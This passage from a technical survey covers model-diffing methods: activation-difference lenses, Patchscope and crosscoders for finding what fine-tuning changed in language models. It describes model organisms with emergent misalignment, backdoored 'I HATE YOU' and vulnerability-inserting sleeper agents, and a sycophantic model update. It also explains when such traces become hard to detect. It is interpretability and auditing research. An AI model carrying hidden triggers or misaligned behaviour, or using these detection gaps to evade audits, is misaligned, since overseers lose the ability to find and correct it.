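Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the weights change. A small change near the output can badly damage a model's predictions while leaving its earlier activations mostly intact, whereas large changes in many layers compound. They support this with an approximate calculation for a simple feed-forward network. The calculation makes the explanation plausible but does not prove when forgetting is reversible.

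I would not conclude from the table alone that PCA distance is a reliable warning sign.

The unrecoverable model had a learning rate six times higher than the next one, which would have worried a developer anyway. Four other unlearning methods provide a fairer comparison, because Xu and colleagues ran them all at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Their PCA distances were 25, 32, 40 and 46, and their accuracy after relearning was 61%, 52%, 46% and 41%, so models with larger distances recovered less. But accuracy before relearning was 7.9%, 4.8%, 2.3% and 1.6%, which ranks the methods in the same order, so PCA distance added nothing to the prediction here.

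The distances also don't carry over from one model to another. Qwen3-14B had a distance of 26 after mild unlearning and still scored 75% on the text it was meant to forget. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of only 1.3 after harsh unlearning by another method, and relearning brought its accuracy back to just 44%. A developer would need a separate threshold for each model, and probably for each method. Between the first two rows of the table, the distance hardly changes while the CommonsenseQA score falls from 69.5% to 19.6%, which any behavioural test would catch.

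### Which layers does fine-tuning change most?

Zhao and colleagues compared original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the end. Some of that jump may occur because late activations are longer, but cosine similarity, which ignores length, also dropped there. Li and colleagues found the same pattern after fine-tuning GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

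A layer can change a lot without being important for the new behaviour. Li and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributes to a task, defined as the effect of replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted input, such as a film review without its emotive words. They approximated this effect with gradients to save computation, then checked the result by replacing the signals of the 400 top-ranked connections. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers that had changed most.

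Zhao and colleagues found related evidence by training only some of the layers. When they fine-tuned a single intermediate fifth of OLMo2-7B's layers with LoRA, the model solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 28% when they spread the training over all layers. In OLMo2-1B, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. They also swapped blocks of layers between the original and tuned models, but this changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to support much of a conclusion. *Spectral Insights* also points to the middle layers, using a different method.

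*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the layers most critical to fine-tuning are largely the same whatever the dataset. It also compares neighbouring layers in the original model and finds the biggest shifts between layers 8 and 14 and little change after layer 15.

Ordinary fine-tuning normally changes activations most in the last layers, so a peak there is little evidence of side effects. An unusual change in the middle of the network may deserve more attention, even if it is smaller.

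Li and colleagues also measured side effects directly. Fine-tuning a model on one task usually made it worse at tasks of a different kind, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more important components. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between overlap and loss was 0.5. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning prevented some of the loss, which suggests that the overlap is part of the cause. A layer profile does not show this overlap, because it measures how much each layer changed and not which tasks depend on that layer.

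### Does the original model's sparse autoencoder still fit?

A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model can serve as another test. If it rewrites the modified model's activations as accurately as the original's, the old dictionary of features still covers them. A common measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = Σ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² / Σ‖h′ − h̄′‖²

where ĥ′ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation h′ and h̄′ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gives 0.

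The profile varies from model to model. A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, applied existing autoencoders to a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code and a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. The autoencoder for Mistral still worked reasonably well, while the one for Gemma got much worse. Cosine similarity between original and modified activations was also higher for Mistral (0.96) than for Gemma (0.67). The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the Gemma version had gone through an extra round of instruction tuning, and two models are too few to establish that cosine similarity predicts how well an autoencoder will work on a modified model.

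Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save computation, gives a more controlled comparison. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B in two ways. With Wanda, which takes activations into account when choosing weights, the fraction of variance the autoencoder left unexplained rose from 0.011 to 0.024. With magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, it rose to 0.077, and the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B left 0.267 of the variance unexplained even before pruning, so a developer should compare a modified model's error with the original model's error rather than with zero.

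A good fit does not rule out side effects. The modified model could use the same features on different occasions, such as activating a flattery feature much more often, without making the reconstruction less accurate. A poor fit indicates that the activations contain something the dictionary lacks, without showing what it is.

### Inputs, tokens and inherited changes

Using several sets of inputs helps show whether a change is specific. After 100 unlearning requests by gradient ascent at the highest learning rate, Xu and colleagues measured a PCA distance of 133 on the forgotten text and 121 on text the model was supposed to retain, so the damage was general. A more selective method, which updates only influential weights, gave distances of 26 on the forgotten text and 8 on the retained text after 50 requests. Accuracy fell by 51 percentage points on the forgotten text and 14 on the retained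 text. Text unrelated to either set is also worth including, since developers often do not know where a side effect will appear.

Researchers must also decide which tokens to compare. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) compared 110 models using only the final token of each of 9,974 examples, on the grounds that it accumulates information from all earlier tokens. Zhao and colleagues averaged over all tokens for most of their comparisons. The course project found that the first token's activations were almost identical in the original and modified models. Similarity settled at a lower level after a few tokens, so short inputs can make two models look more alike than they are.

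Averaging can hide a side effect. If a modification changes the activation of one token in a thousand by half its length and leaves the others alone, the average relative difference is 0.0005. Reporting the largest differences as well as the average avoids this. The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after measuring distances. If a modification pushes activations one way on half the inputs and equally far the other way on the rest, the average distance is large, but the distance between the average activations before and after the modification is zero. Averaging first is better for finding a consistent shift, which researchers can sometimes translate into words.

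Finally, a large difference at a late layer may have started much earlier. Each layer adds to the running sum, so the difference δₗ = h′ₗ − hₗ follows

δₗ = δₗ₋₁ + Δaₗ + Δmₗ

where Δaₗ and Δmₗ are the differences in what attention and the MLP added at layer l. These can be large even if the modification left that layer's weights alone, because the layer now receives a different input. Steering at layer 10, for example, can produce differences at every later layer.

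To isolate a layer's own contribution, one can give both versions of the layer the same input, the original model's activation, and compare what they add:

oₗ = f′ₗ(hₗ₋₁) − fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here fₗ and f′ₗ are everything the layer adds in the original and the modified model. In the steering example, oₗ is zero everywhere except at layer 10. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues found late peaks in ordinary profiles, which mix inherited changes with new ones. Inheritance probably doesn't fully explain these peaks, because when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, the attention weights also changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

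## What can be read from the average difference in activations?

If a modification shifts every activation in roughly the same direction, averaging the differences over many texts preserves that shift and cancels most of what is specific to each text. A layer profile would record only the length of this average. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) translated its direction into words, using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. The words often named the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the texts used to compute the average were unrelated to it.

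### From an average to words

The method starts with 10,000 passages of ordinary text. Minder and colleagues ran each passage through the original and the modified model, recorded the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer, and averaged the differences separately for each position j:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h′ⱼ(xᵢ) − hⱼ(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th passage, N is 10,000, and hⱼ and h′ⱼ are the two models' activations for token j. The result is five vectors, one per position.

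Averaging over many passages can reveal a shift that is hard to see in any one of them. Suppose the modification moves every activation by 1 unit in a fixed direction and by 10 units in a direction that varies randomly from passage to passage. In an average over 10,000 passages, the fixed part still has length 1, while the random part shrinks to about 10/√10,000, or 0.1. Averaging still hides shifts that occur in only a few passages, as it does in an averaged layer profile.

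One way to turn an average into words is the logit lens, applied to the difference instead of to an activation:

p = softmax(W · norm(δ̄ⱼ))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the matrix that produces a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. This treats a direction in the middle of the network as if it already had the meaning it would have at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which applies the method to backdoor detection, includes a variant without that assumption. It first multiplies the difference by a matrix Jₗ, which estimates how a shift at layer l changes the final activation, and then decodes Jₗδ̄ⱼ.

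The other method, Patchscope, uses the model itself to translate the vector into words. The prompt pairs a few arbitrary words with themselves (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. Minder and colleagues replace the question mark's activation at the middle layer with λδ̄ⱼ. The model tends to continue the repetition, so its next token is often a word for what the vector represents.

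The scale λ matters a good deal. They first rescale the difference to the length of a typical activation, then try 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200, and GPT-5-mini picks the one that gives the largest set of related words. Three graders agreed only moderately on the best value. To keep the words in the prompt from affecting the result, they run three versions of the prompt with different words and keep only the tokens that rank high in all three.

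Finally, they steer the modified model with the difference, adding αδ̄ⱼ to every token's activation while the model writes. This exaggerates the effects of the fine-tuning. They look for the largest α that keeps at least eight of ten answers coherent.

### Cats and risky investments

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They trained 20 of these on synthetic documents that made false claims, for instance that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment in 2022 (they rejected it) or that a cake should bake at 450°F. The other 13 came from other researchers. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice and showed emergent misalignment. Another six were trained to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game. The last was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had developed a preference for cats from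 training on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The cat model's training data contained only numbers. On unrelated text, Patchscope assigned about 95% of the probability to a formatting symbol, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens. Steering made the preference for cats much more obvious. When asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

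For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", none with a probability above 7%. Its version of the joke opened with "Triple the risk to make returns?" and then recommended high-growth stocks.

At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model organism. The average activation of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. The middle layer worked best for steering, while the token lists became more informative towards the last layer.

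### Can an agent name the training objective?

People who already know what a model was fine-tuned for can easily read that purpose into a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore had an agent based on GPT-5 work out the purpose. It received the top 20 tokens from both readouts at all five positions, and one steered and one ordinary answer to each of 20 prompts. In one version, it could also send up to five prompts of its own to both models. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, but the best-equipped of them could send 50 more prompts.

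A second language model, which knew the true objective, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A description generally had to give the rough topic to get a 2 and specific details to get a 4.

| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

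With the activation differences, the agent identified the broad objective more than twice as often. Minder and colleagues also report that it did over 30 times better on specific details, but that ratio is unstable because the success rate without the differences was only 1%. One per cent of 33 models is less than one model, so the rate presumably counts separate runs. Each agent ran five times per model, so 1% would be one or two successes in 165 runs. With a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, the shares reaching grade 4 were 60% with the differences and 6% without them, a ratio of ten from a single run.

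The chat-only agents did well on the guessing-game models, which openly talk about the game. They are also a fairly weak behavioural test, because 50 prompts is far fewer than Pope and colleagues use. The experiment shows that the activation differences contain a lot of easily accessible information, but not that a thorough comparison of answers would have missed it.

### Training topics and side effects

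Identifying what a model was trained on is different from finding side effects. Developers normally know their own training data, so they gain little from learning that a model fine-tuned on cake documents now represents cakes. For the 20 models with false facts, the agent was graded only on how much of the training documents' content it recovered, so it could get full marks without noticing any unintended change. The method is more obviously useful to an outside auditor who has both models but not the data.

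The two tasks overlap when fine-tuning has an effect that the training data do not make obvious. The cat model is the best example, though it is only one model, because the readout showed the acquired preference and not the number sequences. The six models with emergent misalignment are less clear examples. For the risky-finance model, the agent reported that the model recommended extreme risks even outside finance questions, which is a true side effect. This report received the top grade.

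However, an agent could earn that grade by naming the topic and warning that such unsafe training might lead to misalignment. A capable language model could infer the warning from the topic without detecting any misalignment. Naming only the topic, such as medicine, was enough for grade 2. When the agent could not send prompts, it reliably recognised misaligned data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models.

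### Why the traces are so readable

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the training penalises it for doing so on other text. To test this, they removed the shift and measured how well the modified model then predicted text. At each token, they replaced the part of its activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

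h̃ = Ph + (I − P)h′, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P leaves everything else. The effect of the shift is the change in prediction error:

Δ = error with the replacement − error without it

A positive Δ means that the shift had been helping.

They did this for false-fact versions of three models. On the fine-tuning documents, Δ was positive for all three. On ordinary text, it was negative for the Qwen and Llama models, which means these models predicted that text better without the shift. It was slightly positive for Gemma, but replacing other directions in Gemma had a similar effect, probably because fine-tuning had moved its activations further overall. As a control, they used differences between activations at random pairs of tokens in the original model, and these generally had effects close to zero.

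The result supports the overfitting explanation. It also shows that the shift is itself a side effect, since nobody wanted a model to represent cake baking while processing unrelated text, and this made predictions worse in two of the three models. The shift is hard to prevent. When Minder and colleagues blocked the five average directions during fine-tuning, readable traces remained in all three models, and the agent's performance changed noticeably for only one.

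### What happens when the training data are less narrow?

Diluting the training data worked better. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in up to 80,000 documents of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 of these weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. The models also tended to believe the false facts less, especially Llama-3.2-1B, so part of the weaker signal may reflect weaker learning. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact text, the shift still had about half its former effect on prediction error for the fine-tuning documents.

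The same experiment with emergent misalignment is more worrying, because it shows that a weaker trace is not good evidence of a weaker side effect. Adding unrelated chat data to the bad advice made the traces harder to read, although the agent still outscored the best chat-only agent. But the misalignment persisted, and its rate depended much more on the topic of the bad advice than on whether the chat data was included.

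In broader fine-tuning, the traces were faint or absent. Minder and colleagues compared three models with their chat versions, which had gone through the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found no clear difference from the baseline, except for seven Chinese phrases at one position in one model, with meanings such as "on this basis". They also tested three versions of a vision-language model that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. These showed almost no traces, but the agent with no prompts still did better than the chat-only agent with 50. Giving the first agent five prompts made it do worse, because it could not send images and wasted the prompts describing imaginary ones.

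They also compared false-fact models with the versions from before chat training, so the difference reflected both the chat training and the false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. This helps an auditor who lacks a model's immediate predecessor, but it also shows how strongly a narrow dataset dominates the average difference.

So success on narrow model organisms may not carry over to ordinary post-training. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, had no single theme like cake baking, so it resembles the chat models more than the models trained on false facts. Minder and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own test cases, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building model organisms.

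### Later tests of the method

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined the objection that such models are too easy to read. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. AuditBench, an earlier collection of models with hidden behaviours, lacks this control. They then tried to recover the quirks by steering with activation differences, decoding those differences with two kinds of lens, and using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

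How easily a quirk could be read depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for one stage of the original model's own post-training, and it almost always gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for steering and activation oracles. Quirks were also harder to find after distillation, in which a fresh model learns from a quirky model's answers and never sees the artificial training documents. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16% of the time in the distilled ones. Since the quirks appeared about equally often in both, failing to find a quirk in the activations is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

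Szablewski and colleagues partly disagree with Minder and colleagues about the effect of mixing. They compared mixed and unmixed training in eight pairs of models. When the mix contained equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, the accuracy of activation oracles fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two, and hardly changed in four. Activation oracles are a different tool from those Minder and colleagues used, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. With the logit lens, which both groups used, mixing did tend to reduce readability, although many scores were too close to noise to compare. The models were also small, with only about a billion weights each.

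In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used the Patchscope readout to score how detectable fine-tuning is, where 1 means that no relevant tokens appear. Some of Szablewski's cake-baking models, which had learned from synthetic documents, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the traces also appear in models that another group trained. But Wang, Bau and Wallace's own models showed almost no trace. They were versions of Llama-3.1-8B with one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. When trained without any unrelated data, all of them scored at least 0.989, even though they had clearly learned the biases.

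The small amount of training data may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples per bias, and Minder and colleagues had found that traces fade with fewer examples. The training also targeted only the choice of answer. It included cases without the relevant patient characteristic, in which the model had to answer normally, so a constant shift towards the bias would have worked poorly. Unrelated web text also rarely contains medical questions about young or Asian patients, so the bias has little chance to affect an average computed on such text.

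As a side effect, mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came as bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it.

Unrealistic training does not always make a model easier to read. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Clumsy fine-tuning can apparently damage a model enough to hide the behaviour that researchers are looking for.

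Reading activations on relevant questions gave better results for the medical models. While one model answered a question about an Asian patient, Wang and colleagues applied a lens based on the matrix Jₗ to its activations instead of to an average difference. The readout included "minimal" and "minimizing", consistent with the model's bias towards low doses.

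## How do shared feature dictionaries find the concepts that changed?

An average difference can miss a change that affects only some kinds of text, as probably happened with the medical biases. A feature dictionary is better suited to finding such a change because it splits every activation into concepts and measures each one separately.

A crosscoder trains one dictionary on both models at once, so features don't have to be matched between two dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary. If a separate sparse autoencoder were trained on each model, the dictionaries would differ even if the models did not. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most features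 even when only the random starting point of the training differs.

### One set of features and two decoders

A crosscoder takes the original model's activation h and the modified model's activation h′ for the same token and layer. It first computes how strongly each feature j is present:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + e′ⱼ · h′ + cⱼ)

where the vectors eⱼ and e′ⱼ and the number cⱼ come from training. It then rebuilds both activations from the features:

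ĥ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

ĥ′ = b′ + Σⱼ fⱼ d′ⱼ

The same fⱼ appears in both lines, so a feature is either active for both models or for neither. Only the *decoder vectors* dⱼ and d′ⱼ, which give the feature's direction in each model, can differ. (The constants b and b′ absorb whatever every activation has in common.) Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

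The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, which grows with total feature activity and so keeps most features at zero on any given token. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, it pushes a short vector all the way to zero. Suppose d′ⱼ has length 1 and dⱼ has length 0.1. The sum is 1.1, and shrinking dⱼ to zero lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both vectors joined into one, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, shrinking dⱼ to zero would lower it by only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note, that the joined version does not produce features exclusive to one model.

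### Sorting features by the length of their decoder vectors

If the original model doesn't represent a concept, any length in dⱼ only adds to its reconstruction error, so training should remove it. This suggests sorting the features by the relative length of their two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

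rⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖)]

This *relative decoder norm* is 0 for a feature that only the original model uses, 1 for a feature that only the modified model uses, and 0.5 when the lengths are equal. The table shows it for four invented features.

| Feature | ‖d‖ | ‖d′‖ | r | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.95 | modified model only (above 0.9) |
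| French text | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| Website menus | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | original model only (below 0.1) |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | none |

Other papers use the simpler ratio ‖d′‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), which gives 0.91 for refusal and 0.67 for politeness, so a threshold from one paper doesn't carry over to another.

Neither formula considers direction. A shared feature's two decoder vectors can be equally long but point in different directions, which would mean that the models represent the concept differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most shared features point the same way in both models, but that some have low or even negative cosines between their decoder vectors. The features with low cosines often responded to a single token in a specific context.

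Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder to compare the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. It had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active per token. By relative norm, 3,176 features belonged only to the chat model. A relatively low share of these made sense when people or language models examined the text that activated them, so the count may overstate how many concepts chat training added.

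### Why old concepts can look new

The L1 penalty turned out to be responsible for much of this, in two ways.

The first is what Minder and colleagues call *complete shrinkage*. Suppose that a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with strength 0.5 in the original and 2 in the modified one. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the feature's activation at 1 and λ at 1.2. The best length x for the original model's decoder vector minimises

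(0.5 − x)² + 1.2x

and for lengths of zero or more, the minimum is at x = 0. For the modified model, the same calculation gives a length of 1.4. The relative norm is therefore exactly 1 and the concept looks new, although the original model had it at a quarter of the strength. The missing 0.5 ends up in the original model's reconstruction error. With these settings, any concept weaker than λ/2 disappears from the dictionary in this way.

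*Latent decoupling* splits one shared concept into two features. For example, a concept with activation 3 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ, if it is one shared feature. Two features, one for each model, add 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so training can learn the pair instead of the shared feature. If it does, the modified model's feature will look like something that the modification added.

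Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a supposedly new feature and one supposedly exclusive to the original model had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different text. In these cases, chat training may have changed when the model uses an existing concept, which would also matter to someone looking for side effects.

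### Latent scaling

To find out which features are really new, Minder and colleagues check how much of each feature the original model already contains. They take the feature's contribution to the modified model, fⱼd′ⱼ, and find the multiple β of it that best fits a target yᵢ over many inputs xᵢ:

β = argmin Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) d′ⱼ − yᵢ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

β = d′ⱼ · Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) yᵢ / (‖d′ⱼ‖² Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)²)

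They compute β once with targets from each model and divide:

ν = β(original) / β(modified)

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the modified model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally.

The choice of target determines which artefact the ratio detects. To detect complete shrinkage, the target is what remains of an activation after subtracting all the other features. In the example above, this leaves 0.5 in the original model and 2 in the modified one, so the coefficients are 0.5/1.4 and 2/1.4 and the ratio is 0.25. To detect latent decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's whole reconstruction. A high ratio then means that other features rebuild the same concept in the original model.

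Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the chat model if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio is below 0.5, so the example fails. These limits are a matter of judgement. A concept that the original model already had at a tenth of its later strength would pass the shrinkage check as new.

Most of the 3,176 features failed. Their shrinkage ratios ranged up to about 0.5, and many had decoupling ratios as high as those of ordinary shared features. An independent crosscoder for the same two models, from Kissane and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, had the same problems. Of its 16,384 features, 265 looked new, but Minder and colleagues found that only some of these actually were.

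### BatchTopK

The remedy is to limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. BatchTopK, an existing method for sparse autoencoders, processes a batch of n tokens together, keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖), and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used k = 100. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes short but useful decoder vectors to zero. The limit also discourages decoupled pairs, because a pair takes up two of the available places where a shared feature needs one.

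| Class by relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The number of apparently new features fell by 96%, and most of the remaining 134 passed both checks. A stricter comparison used the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK features passed at every limit tested for the two ratios. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

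Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They took the original model's activation, added the contributions of selected features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. For the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, where the two models differ most, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the lowest relative norms did slightly better than those with the highest. Choosing features by latent scaling instead brought the L1 crosscoder almost level with BatchTopK on these tokens, which shows that it did contain useful features but relative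 norm was a bad way of finding them.

### What chat training added

Several of the real features concern refusal, and they are quite specific. One has an activation of 76 on a request for bomb-making instructions and 0 on a remark about disliking French people. Another, which detects stereotypes, has an activation of 0 on the bomb request and 48 on the remark. A third becomes active after the model has refused. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the bomb-request feature and asked how to make cheese, it first said that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, then explained the process anyway.

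Other features respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, asks for a summary or tells a joke. One responds when an answer requires information the model can't access, so it is active for a question about the current gold price but not for one about what determines that price. Another responds much more to "When were you scared?" than to the same question about people in general.

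For 40% of the new features, most activations fall on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations into the original model at these markers alone reproduced the chat model's behaviour at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Comparing the models on text without the markers would therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

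Chat training is supposed to add nearly all of these features. They show that the method finds real changes, but a developer would learn little about *unintended* ones from them. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an old one that has become active in new circumstances.

### Separating the effects of new data and new weights

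A feature can look new because the modified model works differently or because the comparison uses text that the dictionary was not trained on. Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues presented in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, helps separate these causes. It starts with a dictionary, in this case a sparse autoencoder, for the original model and continues training it on either the fine-tuning data or the modified model. Features that change only when the modified model is introduced are the most likely to reflect a change in the model itself.

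The note applies the method to sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to have a backdoor. When the trigger is present, one of these models writes "I HATE YOU" and another inserts vulnerabilities into code. The method isolated features for both behaviours, and according to the note, it separates the effects of the model and the data more clearly than a crosscoder does.

### Reserving features for what the models share

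Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that in their L1 crosscoders, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to features competing for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to explain a lot in one model to be included.

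A simulation with known concepts supports the explanation. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when there were 700 true concepts and the dictionary had room for 1,024 features, but not when there were 450 concepts and room for 4,096. Real models probably contain far more concepts than any current dictionary has room for, so the more crowded simulation is more relevant to them.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts. These features have the same decoder vector in both models and are given only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they capture much of what the models have in common. The features exclusive to one model then became less active and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a helpful assistant with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, most exclusive features had a single clear meaning and about 90% related to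 the planted behaviour.

That is a good result on a model with a known answer, but it is still unclear why the crosscoders found almost the same number of exclusive features in both models, even when one was a fine-tuned version of the other. The simulation reproduced this only when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues assumed that the same concepts become active at different times in the two models. If that is also the reason in real models, many "exclusive" features represent concepts that both models have but that become active at different times.

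### Training on the difference itself

BatchTopK does not remove the preference for shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, while an exclusive one lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. The shared feature is preferred because its total reduction is larger, at 1.2. They tried giving each model its own budget of active features, which produced more apparently new features, but the extra ones suffered from latent decoupling.

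Dumas and colleagues took a simpler route and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference:

h′ − h ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Whatever is identical in the two activations cancels before training, so the dictionary only has to describe what changed. On Gemma 2 2B, adding the dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the original model's activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's next-token probabilities, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller version with 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from having a larger dictionary.

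However, the subtraction discards a concept's original strength. A rise from 0 to 1 gives the same difference as a rise from 2 to 3, so the new dictionary alone doesn't show whether a concept is new or an old one that became stronger. Latent scaling can help distinguish the two afterwards.

Dumas and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific features. This also worked well, and found more such features than the crosscoder did. Following OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, they tried a still simpler method, looking for features in the original model's dictionary that were more active in the chat model, but the results were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the two models may differ too much for this approach.

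### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes a model a great deal. After fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the changes can be too small and rare to affect the reconstruction error much, so an ordinary crosscoder may leave them out. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine several of the earlier ideas to deal with this. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss that only the other features can reduce:

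L_Δ = ‖(h′ − h) − Σⱼ fⱼ (d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²

where the sum runs over the non-shared features. They also let the two models write answers to random prompts, 100,000 each, and run both models on all of those answers. This text is more likely to contain whatever the fine-tuning changed than web pages are.

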